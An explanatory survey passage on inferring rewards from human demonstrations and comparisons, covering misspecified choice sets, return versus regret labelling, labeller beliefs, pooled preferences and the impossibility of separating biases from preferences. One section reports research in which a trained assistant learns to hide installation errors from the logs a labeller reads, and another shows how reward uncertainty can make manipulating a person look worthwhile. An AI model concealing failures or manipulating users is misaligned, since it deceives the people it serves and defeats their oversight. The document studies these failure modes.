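*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

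One experiment tested the effect of such mistakes in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from a limited set, and a robot inferred the reward twice, once with the correct list of options and once with a wrong one. The regret is the return the robot lost by using the wrong list. There were 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's list | Mean regret |
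|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person did not have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the robot often chose the same behaviour with either list. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. A regret below zero means the robot did better with the wrong list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same option from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's.

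The disastrous errors happen when the person chooses the worst option on the learner's list. Suppose a traveller knows only the poor route, worth 1, and a ferry, worth 0, and sensibly takes the poor route. The learner's list includes the three road routes but not the ferry, so it interprets the choice as a rejection of the good and direct routes and infers that the poor route is the best of the three. If the ferry had also been on the list, the choice would at least have shown that the poor route is better than the ferry.

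Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to list too many options than too few. However, longer lists can cause errors too, as when a researcher counts the two lanes of the good road as separate routes. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their lists at random, but real people's options aren't random. In their one realistic case, the person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal. This extra option caused a regret of 0.67, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

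### When irrationality is informative

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference under the correct model of a biased person with inference that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. The Boltzmann assumption made inference much worse, both in randomly generated decision processes and in a driving simulation. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. With a short-sighted person, even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better. Hong and colleagues summarise the work as showing that inference can be more accurate with a demonstrator whose type of irrationality is known than with an optimal one.

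The walk past the doughnut shop shows how this is possible. If a perfectly rational person who doesn't discount walks straight to the café, we learn only that they prefer the café to a doughnut. Now suppose we know that the person is sophisticated and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and we see them take the six-step detour. If they valued the café at more than four times a doughnut, they could have walked past the shop without giving in. If they valued it at less than 2.3 times a doughnut, the detour would not have been worth it. Because we know how strong the temptation is, we can infer that they value the café at between 2.3 and four times a doughnut. A learner that didn't account for the bias would mistake the detour for a preference for longer walks.

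### Acting and teaching

Demonstrators also differ in whether they are acting for themselves or teaching. A traveller on the way to work chooses a route for its reward, while a teacher chooses one for what the learner will conclude from it and may accept a lower reward. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning allows for teaching, because the human gains from helping the robot understand what they want.

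Suppose a learner knows that the good route is worth 3, but not whether the direct route is worth 2 and the poor route 1, or the reverse. The order matters if the good route closes. A trip along the good route is equally likely in both cases, so it gives no information. A teacher who values the direct route at 2 would therefore take it, although it isn't their favourite. After seeing that trip, a learner that assumes the teacher is an ordinary traveller with β = 1 becomes 73% confident that the direct route is second best.

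A learner can err by mistaking a lesson for ordinary travel, or the reverse. If the teacher takes the direct route ten times, a learner that considers other rewards and expects ordinary travel will conclude that the direct route is best. If an ordinary traveller takes the direct route once, a learner that expects a lesson will treat the trip as proof that this route is second best. That conclusion has a 27% chance of being wrong, because ordinary travellers sometimes take their least favourite route.

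Freedman and colleagues count a wrong assumption about how far someone is teaching as a form of misspecification, and cite a 2019 paper by Milli and Dragan on the subject, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. There is a simple argument that assuming ordinary behaviour is the safer mistake when the human and the robot share the same payoff. Call the person who acts for themselves H₀, and let R₀ be the robot that responds best to H₀. Let H₁ be the teacher who responds best to R₀, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

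U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because the teacher chose the best behaviour for that robot, and the second because R₀ is the best robot for someone who isn't teaching. A teacher with a robot designed to learn from ordinary behaviour therefore does at least as well as an ordinary person with a robot designed to learn from teaching. This assumes that the teacher knows how the robot will interpret their behaviour, and real teachers may be wrong about that.

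### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator may also still be learning what they like while the observer watches. Someone new to a film service might try many genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from such a person's actions under two assumptions about how the person learns.

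The weaker assumption is that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning their average shortfall from the best possible behaviour approaches zero. The observer can then predict that the best action in each state is whatever the person did there last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total shortfall from following these predictions exceeds the person's own by at most 1 for each state. But the observer can't learn how good the other actions are, because a person who always takes the same action has no regret whether the alternatives are worthless or just as good.

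The stronger assumption is that the person is Boltzmann-rational with respect to their current estimate of each action's value, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then recover the differences in value from how often the person takes each action. Suppose a traveller chooses between the good and direct routes at random for 50 mornings and then learns their true values. After 100 mornings, they have taken the good route about 62% of the time, so the observer infers a value gap of 0.47, when the true gap is 1. After 1,000 mornings, the inferred gap is 0.94.

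Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the person's total error after T steps grows in proportion to √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, at about √(T log T), so the average error per step still approaches zero. The observer must know the inverse temperature, and the guarantee is weak if the person takes some actions very rarely. The result also assumes that the person's estimate of every action's value eventually becomes accurate, which may never happen for people with limited time and attention.

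## What must be assumed about a person who compares?

Some assumptions about demonstrators aren't needed for labellers. A labeller can compare two backflips without being able to do one, so it doesn't matter whether they can carry out the actions they would choose. There is also no uncertainty about the labeller's options, because they are exactly the two clips shown. If the labeller counts only the reward inside each clip, they don't need to plan or to know where actions lead.

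Learning from comparisons instead requires the labeller to see everything that affects the reward and to judge the clips by the quantity the model uses. The labeller's mistakes must also follow the pattern the model assumes. If several people label the clips, a single reward function must fit all their answers.

### Return or regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a clip by its return. Knox and colleagues object that this ignores where the clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher return because the scrape reduces the reward and the first car hasn't hit the wall yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

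Their alternative is regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V*(first state) − (return of the clip + V*(last state)),

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. In general, regret is minus the sum of the optimal advantages of the actions in the clip. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, with negative regret in place of the return.

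The two models predict opposite preferences between the road to the junction and the direct road. The junction road has a return of 0 and the direct road has a return of 2, so a labeller with β = 1 who judges by return prefers the junction road with probability 0.119. The junction road has a regret of 0, because it is the best first step, and the direct road has a regret of 1, so a labeller with the same β who judges by regret prefers the junction road with probability 0.731. The models always give the same probability when both clips start in the same state and run to the end, and outcomes are certain. For example, both give a probability of 0.731 that the labeller prefers the good route to the direct one.

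When outcomes depend on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck. Someone who judges by regret would rate buying a lottery ticket poorly even if the ticket won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the labelling screen can influence which they judge.

### An experiment with known rewards

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues needed to know their participants' reward function in advance. They recruited 143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. The researchers told the workers that the aim was to make as much money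 as possible.

Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips, including many pairs for which the models predict different preferences. The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences.

The next table shows how well each model predicted answers that the researchers held back from fitting. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each answer, so lower is better. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability.

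| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Return and the two state values, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

In the last model, the weight on the final state's value was 0.94 times the weight on the return, and the weight on the first state's value was −0.53 times the weight on the return. Both relative weights would be 0 under the return model, and they would be 1 and −1 under the regret model. People therefore took almost full account of where a clip ended, but only about half as much account of where it began.

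This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward in the clip, at least when they know the rules well. It is weaker evidence for the exact regret formula, since the model with fitted weights did better. Even that model left most of the variation in the answers unexplained. The experiment also used a single small map, and the researchers designed the game to make the best move hard for people to work out from most squares.

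The choice of model affected the machine's behaviour most when data were scarce. Both models led to near-optimal deliveries with 180 or more answers, but the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 90. With only the first batch of clips, the return model had done worse than a van moving at random, so the researchers collected a second batch designed to improve it.

### Planning comes back

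To calculate regret, a program needs V* for the states where the clips start and end. V* depends on the candidate reward, so the program has to work out the best behaviour for every reward it tries, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

Knox and colleagues estimated V* with a shortcut that works when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Before fitting, they computed the expected feature totals for each of 70 policies from every state. For any set of weights, each policy's value is then a weighted sum of its totals, and the highest of the 70 values is the estimate. The method was slower than fitting returns, and it is unclear how to choose the policies in advance for a complicated task.

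Regret also brings back assumptions about the person. The labeller must recognise the best behaviour, which requires knowing where actions lead and what is possible afterwards. A labeller who has never heard of the good road thinks the junction is worth 1, and prefers the junction road to the direct road only 27% of the time. A program that is given the other rewards and treats the labeller's judgements of regret as correct will infer from these preferences that the good road is worth no more than 1.

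Comparisons judged by regret also have the ambiguity found in behaviour, because potential shaping leaves advantages, and therefore regret, unchanged. A labeller who judges by regret prefers the junction road to the direct road 73% of the time under both the true reward and the reward shaped with a potential of 5 at the junction. The theorem that comparisons of segments reveal the whole reward assumes that the labeller judges by return. If the labeller judges by regret, even unlimited comparisons can't show which road is better during the roadworks.

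On the usual map, however, regret has an advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret determine the best policies for any fixed clip length, even if the labeller never errs and the discount rate is unknown. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the clips at the top of the ranking show which actions are best. Perfect comparisons by return don't always determine the best policies. Comparisons by regret can also reveal a constant added to every reward if it changes which route is best, even when the clips are equally long.

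Judgements based on regret are therefore more useful for guiding behaviour in the environment where the labeller made the comparisons, while those based on return are better for transferring the reward to a new environment.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most programs assume that labellers judge by return. If labellers actually judge by regret, the program's estimate is an approximation of the optimal advantage, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out. On the road map, it would ideally find these numbers:

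| | Junction road | Direct road | Good road | Poor road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The advantage, used as a reward, gives returns of 0 for the good route, −1 for the direct one and −2 for the poor one. The order and the gaps are both correct. This is potential shaping again, with V* as the potential. More generally, mistaking the advantage for a reward preserves the best policies at any discount rate as long as the best action in every state scores exactly zero.

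Using the estimated advantage as the reward can make learning easier, because an action's advantage already includes its later consequences. A machine with the correct advantages doesn't need to plan, since it can pick the action with the highest advantage in each state. In 100 simulated tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. This may explain why programs built on the return model work well although the model describes people poorly.

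The mistake does harm when the environment changes. During the roadworks, the junction road still scores higher than the alternative, 0 to −1, so the machine takes that road and gets a true average return of 1.5 instead of 2.

It can also do harm without any change. When the clips are equally long, a program that assumes the person judges by return still can't determine the constant, so its scores might all be 2 too low. The good route would then total −4 and the direct route −3, so a machine that maximises the total would take the direct route. A machine that picks the highest score at each fork would still take the good route.

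In tasks where a machine can return to an earlier state, such errors can make it avoid ending the task or end it too soon. If some loop has a positive total score, the machine gains by going round it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the machine will head for an ending even when it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues compared maximising the total with picking the highest score in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better one in 73 of those. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for waiting, brought the best scores closer to zero but did not hold them at zero.

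The same question arises for chatbots, which developers have often trained to maximise the score of each reply separately, even though a conversation has several turns. If labellers judge by return, this undervalues a clarifying question that leads to a better answer in the next turn. If they judge by regret, the score for the question already includes the value of that better answer, so maximising one reply at a time is correct. Knox and colleagues consider regret a more consistent explanation of why the method works. But their evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery game, and chatbot labellers may judge differently.

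### What the labeller expects of the machine

The regret model assumes that the labeller imagines perfect behaviour after the clip ends. They might instead imagine what this particular machine would do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model in which people judge actions by their advantage under the policy they believe the machine will follow. The table shows this model's chance of each preference when the labeller expects the machine to toss a coin at the junction, alongside the chances from the other two models.

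| The labeller judges by | Junction road over direct road | Good road over junction road |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 12% | 95% |
| Regret | 73% | 50% |
| Advantage, expecting a coin toss at the junction | 50% | 73% |

Dandekar and colleagues found that changing human labellers' beliefs about the machine's abilities significantly changed their preferences. If those beliefs follow the machine's current performance, a labeller may answer the same question differently early and late in training, and a program that combines the answers will treat the change as noise.

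Dandekar and colleagues also ask what labellers should believe. In one of their examples, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a labeller who judges by regret prefers it. If the trained car steers imperfectly, following that preference could send it off the cliff. They define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy that training can produce from the available comparisons. In their simulations, labellers who assumed perfect behaviour often produced worse policies than labellers whose beliefs were close to this ideal. Assuming perfect behaviour would be right if comparisons were unlimited and error-free and the machine could learn any policy.

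Nobody knows the ideal belief before training, and Dandekar and colleagues don't propose calculating it in practice. They do suggest telling labellers what the machine can and can't do.

### Labellers who see only part

Labellers can also be wrong about what has already happened. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read, and someone who rates a programming assistant may see only a summary of its work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that such a labeller forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced the observations, and then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on the expected return under that belief.

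In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the labeller reads the log. The assistant can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and a success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because the user discovers it later. When the log is empty, the labeller assigns probability q to a hidden failure and 1 − q to the assistant never having tried, which is worth 0.

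| Policy | True average return | Average return as the labeller sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 3 − q |

If q is below one half, hiding errors looks better, and a program that assumes the labeller saw everything will train the assistant to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy's return looks higher because the policy makes the labeller overestimate it more. The term doesn't imply intention. In their simulations, the learned policy switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

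A labeller can also be too suspicious. Some installations produce no message when they succeed. If the labeller takes silence to mean that the assistant did nothing, training favours a long log showing that the work was done, even if the labeller would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which a policy reduces the labeller's underestimates but lowers true return.

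They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if what happened fully determines what the labeller sees and the policy that looks best is not the best one. The apparent return equals the true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

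A labeller who knew exactly how the assistant behaves could avoid the error. If the assistant always hides its failures and the labeller knows this, q is 1 and the apparent return is 2, which is correct. Real labellers rarely know this much about a policy that is still changing.

Lang and colleagues tested whether a program could correct for the labeller's limited view by giving it the labeller's exact beliefs in four simulated settings. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. A program that assumed full observation found it in none. The correction can fail because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The program can infer only an average of the rewards for the two cases from the labeller's answers, so a reward that strongly favours hiding can fit them perfectly. Unlike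 potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best in the original environment. When no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

The learning program may have a limited view too. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a program that can't observe relevant facts such as a user's goals or how the user interpreted a reply. Two users may type the same message when one wants a quick answer and the other an explanation. The program estimates the hidden facts from the history, using a model it has learned from data, and then fits the reward to those estimates. More comparisons shrink one part of the bound on the reward's error, but they don't remove the part caused by errors in the learned model.

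The guarantee requires hidden facts to change quickly enough that old errors fade. A goal that never changes can't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover some of the cases that motivate the work. The method might still work in those cases, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Several labellers, one reward

A single reward function puts all options in one order. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the person's preferences must therefore be complete, meaning that the person can rank any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In Drago and colleagues' model, labellers can call two options incomparable, which violates completeness. Combining several people's answers can violate transitivity even if each person is consistent.

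Imagine that three labellers rank the three routes as follows:

| Labeller | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Good | Direct | Poor |
| Ben | Direct | Poor | Good |
| Chloe | Poor | Good | Direct |

Two of the three prefer the good route to the direct one, two prefer the direct route to the poor one, and two prefer the poor route to the good one. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no reward function can give the preferred route in every pair the higher reward. The Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers gives all three routes the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, although the true share is always two thirds. The fitted reward alone would make it look as if nobody cares which route the machine takes.

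Pooling labellers' comparisons can cause problems even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 60% of labellers rank the routes in the order good, direct, poor, and the other 40% rank them direct, poor, good. A majority puts the good route first. But when labellers compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward ranks options by the share of comparisons they win. The good route wins 60% of its comparisons. The direct route wins 40% against the good route and 100% against the poor one, or 70% overall, so it gets the highest reward. If the researchers had left out the poor route, the good route would have come first, so the result depends on which options they included as well as on what people want.

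These problems arise because the program has no information about who gave each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed this kind of missing information, often called hidden context, in 2023. Lang and colleagues describe that analysis as complementary to their own work, in which the labeller, rather than the learning algorithm, lacks information.

Hidden context can also conceal how much a decision matters to a minority. Suppose a new road layout is worth 1 more than the old one to 80% of people and 10 less to the other 20%, who use wheelchairs. With β = 1, people in the majority prefer the new layout 73% of the time and wheelchair users almost never do, so the new layout wins 58% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted reward is therefore 0.34 higher for the new layout, even though the average change in value is −1.2. An objection counts as at most one vote, however strong it is, and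 the program can't interpret the wheelchair users' answers differently because it can't tell which answers are theirs.

Recording who answered would let the program fit a separate reward for each group. Someone would still have to decide how to combine the rewards, and comparing the sizes of the reward gaps across groups would require knowing each group's inverse temperature. Knox and colleagues call the usual practice of combining different people's preferences convenient but flawed. The practice was less of a problem in their delivery game, where everyone had learned the same payoffs.

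### Mistakes in the labels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make mistakes mainly when two options are close in value. Knox and colleagues' study suggests that they also make mistakes when the values are far apart. Of the 85 people who passed a test on the game's rules, 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep, although this cost $50 and most moves cost $1 or $2.

After removing those people, Knox and colleagues tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer to the return and regret models, as Christiano and colleagues had done. Knox's team was surprised that this didn't improve the predictions, possibly because the filter had already removed everyone who made the most obvious kind of mistake. They could recognise these mistakes because they had set the payoffs themselves. A company that collects preferences about chatbot replies has no known payoffs to check them against.

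Random mistakes make reward gaps look smaller, but systematic mistakes can create gaps that don't exist. Suppose that on one pair in five, hurried labellers pick the longer response without reading either. Between two equally good responses, the longer one then wins 60% of the time, so its estimated reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Collecting more comparisons from the same labellers would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

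Training can make such mistakes more common, because it favours whatever responses the labellers overrate. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators see only part of what happened or have limited time. An error rate measured before training may therefore be lower than the error rate on the trained model's responses.

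## Can human error be learned along with the reward?

If a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward, one remedy is to learn the human model from the data too. Evans and colleagues did this with a short list of possible biases, but the list may omit the bias that matters. Without a list, a program would have to work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, and argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

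### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p is the human model, now treated as unknown. It is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, beliefs and biases. The observer knows the policy π = p(R) completely, including what the person would do in states they never reach.

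The proof pairs an arbitrary reward with a planner p that returns π for every reward. This pair fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, a traveller who takes the good route every morning may hate it, if they would take it whatever their preferences.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't reduce this ambiguity, though it reduced the earlier kinds. When roadworks cut the share of travellers on the junction road from 76% to 39%, we could rule out two false rewards because we assumed that the travellers planned in the same known way throughout. Without that assumption, both records also fit a planner that returns 76% in normal conditions and 39% during roadworks whatever the reward is.

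Without information about the planner, a machine therefore can't infer anything about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward. On the road map, if each road's reward lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 3. The machine's safest policy takes the direct route 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, and its expected loss can still be 1.8.

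### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same preference would pick out the right planner and reward. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Suppose a perfect traveller always takes the good route. The table shows five pairs that fit this behaviour, and what a machine would do if it maximised the reward in each pair.

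| Planner | Junction, direct, good, poor | Machine takes | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly (the true pair) | 0, 2, 3, 1 | Good route | 3 |
| Ignores the reward | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Any route | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Takes the next road with the highest reward | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Good route | 3 |
| Takes the next road with the lowest reward | −1, 0, −1, 0 | Direct route | 2 |
| Plans perfectly for the lowest return | 0, −2, −3, −1 | Poor route | 1 |

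The three middle pairs are degenerate because either the planner or the reward contains the whole policy and the other contributes almost nothing. The last pair reverses both halves of the true one, so it describes someone who is very good at bringing about what they don't want.

The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest pairs that fit. Applying a pair's planner to its reward produces the policy. This takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also turn the policy into each degenerate pair. For example, to reward whatever the traveller does, the program only has to check whether an action matches the policy. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the true one.

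The length of these programs depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair is enormously long. They therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which building the degenerate pairs or reversing a pair adds at most a small amount c to the length. The result follows almost immediately from that definition, so the main question is whether ordinary languages meet it. They seem to, since finding the best action takes only a loop and a comparison.

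Even when c is small, the true pair and its reverse can have very different probabilities. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if reversing the true pair adds ten bits, the true pair is about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed one. But in a language with a built-in command for finding a minimum and none for a maximum, the reversed pair might be more probable. In either case, the difference would come from the programming language and not from anything we know about the person.

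Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a simplicity prior would favor the wrong answers. Their three arguments for this vary in strength.

Human biases are detailed. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner-reward pair has to include the size of each such effect. But the policy already includes what people pay, so these details make the pair more complex than the policy only if the pair must contain something the policy doesn't.

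The second argument tries to show that it must. People disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within them. In a 1974 study of a puzzle about gambles, participants gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one decomposition therefore adds information about who is judging, though it may not add much. Picking one of a thousand reasonable pairs would take only ten bits if we had a program that could generate them, but nobody has one.

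Their last argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer a reasonable pair from behaviour. They call this indicative but not a proof. It is weak evidence, because short programs can be very hard to find.

The main conclusion holds without the conjecture. If the true pair were as simple as the policy, it would only match the degenerate pairs in simplicity, and the reversed pair would be as simple as before.

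Other measures of complexity don't help much either. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's allows the planner that looks one road ahead. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but one can still divide the possible situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference.

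### Do comparisons avoid the problem?

A labeller's answers also come from a reward and a rule for turning it into judgements, so the one-line proof applies to them too. Someone who would give the same answers whatever they wanted is compatible with every reward. Assuming the Bradley-Terry model rules this person out, but it doesn't rule out the reversal. Changing the sign of both the inverse temperature and the reward leaves every probability the same:

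β · (G₁ − G₂) = (−β) · ((−G₁) − (−G₂)).

A labeller with β = 1 who values the good and direct routes at 3 and 2 prefers the good one 73% of the time. So does a labeller with β = −1 who values them at −3 and −2. Any set of answers is equally likely from either labeller, so more comparisons can't distinguish them.

The usual method avoids this by assuming that β is positive. Christiano and colleagues set it to 1, which fixes both the scale and the sign of the reward. The sign matters more, because a reward with the wrong sign makes the machine seek out what the labeller likes least, whereas a wrong scale doesn't change which route is best. Models of demonstrators need the same assumption. Under maximum causal entropy, flipping the signs of both the reward and β also flips the sign of the soft values, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume that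 their learner's β is at least zero.

The justification is different in each case. We assume that a labeller understood the instruction to pick the better clip and is answering sincerely, while we assume that a demonstrator's actions serve their goals reasonably well.

Comparing options sincerely usually takes less skill than demonstrating good behaviour. If a labeller picks the better clip more than half the time on every pair, enough answers reveal the correct order of all the clips. A demonstrator would have to take the best action more often than any other in every state, which requires knowing where actions lead and planning ahead. A beginner at chess can truthfully say that they would rather win, but an observer who assumed their moves were rational would conclude that they prefer losing.

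But a sincere answer can still be wrong if the labeller sees only part of what happened, and we can't infer the pattern of a labeller's mistakes from their sincerity. Labellers who judge by regret also do have to plan.

Words and conduct can also conflict, as when a smoker says they want to quit. An observer can treat either the smoking as a mistake or the statement as empty. The second reading follows from the economic theory of revealed preference, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this can go too far, because a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. The two readings can't be told apart from the record of what the person says and does, because making a statement is itself an action, and a planner that produces insincere statements fits the record just as well.

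The impossibility result therefore also applies to learning from comparisons, which requires an assumption about how honestly people answer instead of how well they act. This assumption is often more plausible and sometimes easier to check.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They concern the reward or the planner, they can't be deduced from observation, and they let a program choose between pairs of planner and reward that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for them to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

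We constantly make such assumptions when we judge what others want and where they went wrong, and our judgments often agree. Since the impossibility result applies to people as well as programs, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't learn by observing behaviour.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) proposes a model of how people judge flawed behaviour. In this model, an observer assumes that others plan only a few steps ahead, sometimes confuse their goal with a similar one, and sometimes carry out an action they didn't plan. Such an observer would infer that someone locked out of their house probably forgot their keys, not that they wanted to be outside. The paper hypothesises that this model explains people's judgements better than one that assumes everyone plans perfectly.

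We could also write the assumptions down. The blog post *Normative assumptions* starts from the rule that a person's stated regret is accurate, then considers extending it to other things people say. If a traveller takes the direct route and says, "I should have gone the other way," then under this rule the trip was a mistake, which no record of trips could have shown. Such rules still need a way to handle contradictions in what people say. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed how people described their values.

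Another option is to look at how a person reached a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet from a confident opponent. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, but both explain the call. Inspecting the player's decision procedure would show whether it used the cards or the opponent's manner, but only to someone who already knew which parts of the procedure represented each. Identifying those parts in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

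The choice of assumption matters more when the machine can influence the person. If an advertisement makes someone buy a product, either they are rational and wanted it, or the advertisement exploited a weakness in their planner. Both explanations fit the purchase, and even a small probability that the person is rational can make manipulation look worthwhile. Suppose leaving the person alone has a value of 10, while making them crave something easy to supply has a value of 2,000 if the craving counts as what they want and 0 if it doesn't. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to the craving counting, manipulation has an expected value of 20, so the machine would choose it over leaving the person alone.

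There may also be no correct pair to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that people approximately maximise anything, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. It emphasises that people often construct their preferences and that some values can't be measured on one scale. On this view, adding normative assumptions would still produce a reward, but the researcher would have partly made it up.

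### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used simulated people to test how much a program can learn with only a few mild assumptions. They credit the impossibility argument to a 2015 post by Paul Christiano as well as to Armstrong and Mindermann, and get around it with two assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The second is either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher knows the reward in some of the tasks.

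The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards and moves sometimes slipped sideways. There were six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, two that discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), a short-sighted one, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would lead. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann-rational rule. The planner was a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm.

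With known rewards, the program trained the planner on 7,000 tasks and then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. Without known rewards, it first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows the true return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the demonstrators in each group.

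| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational choice | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 87 | 86 | 86 |
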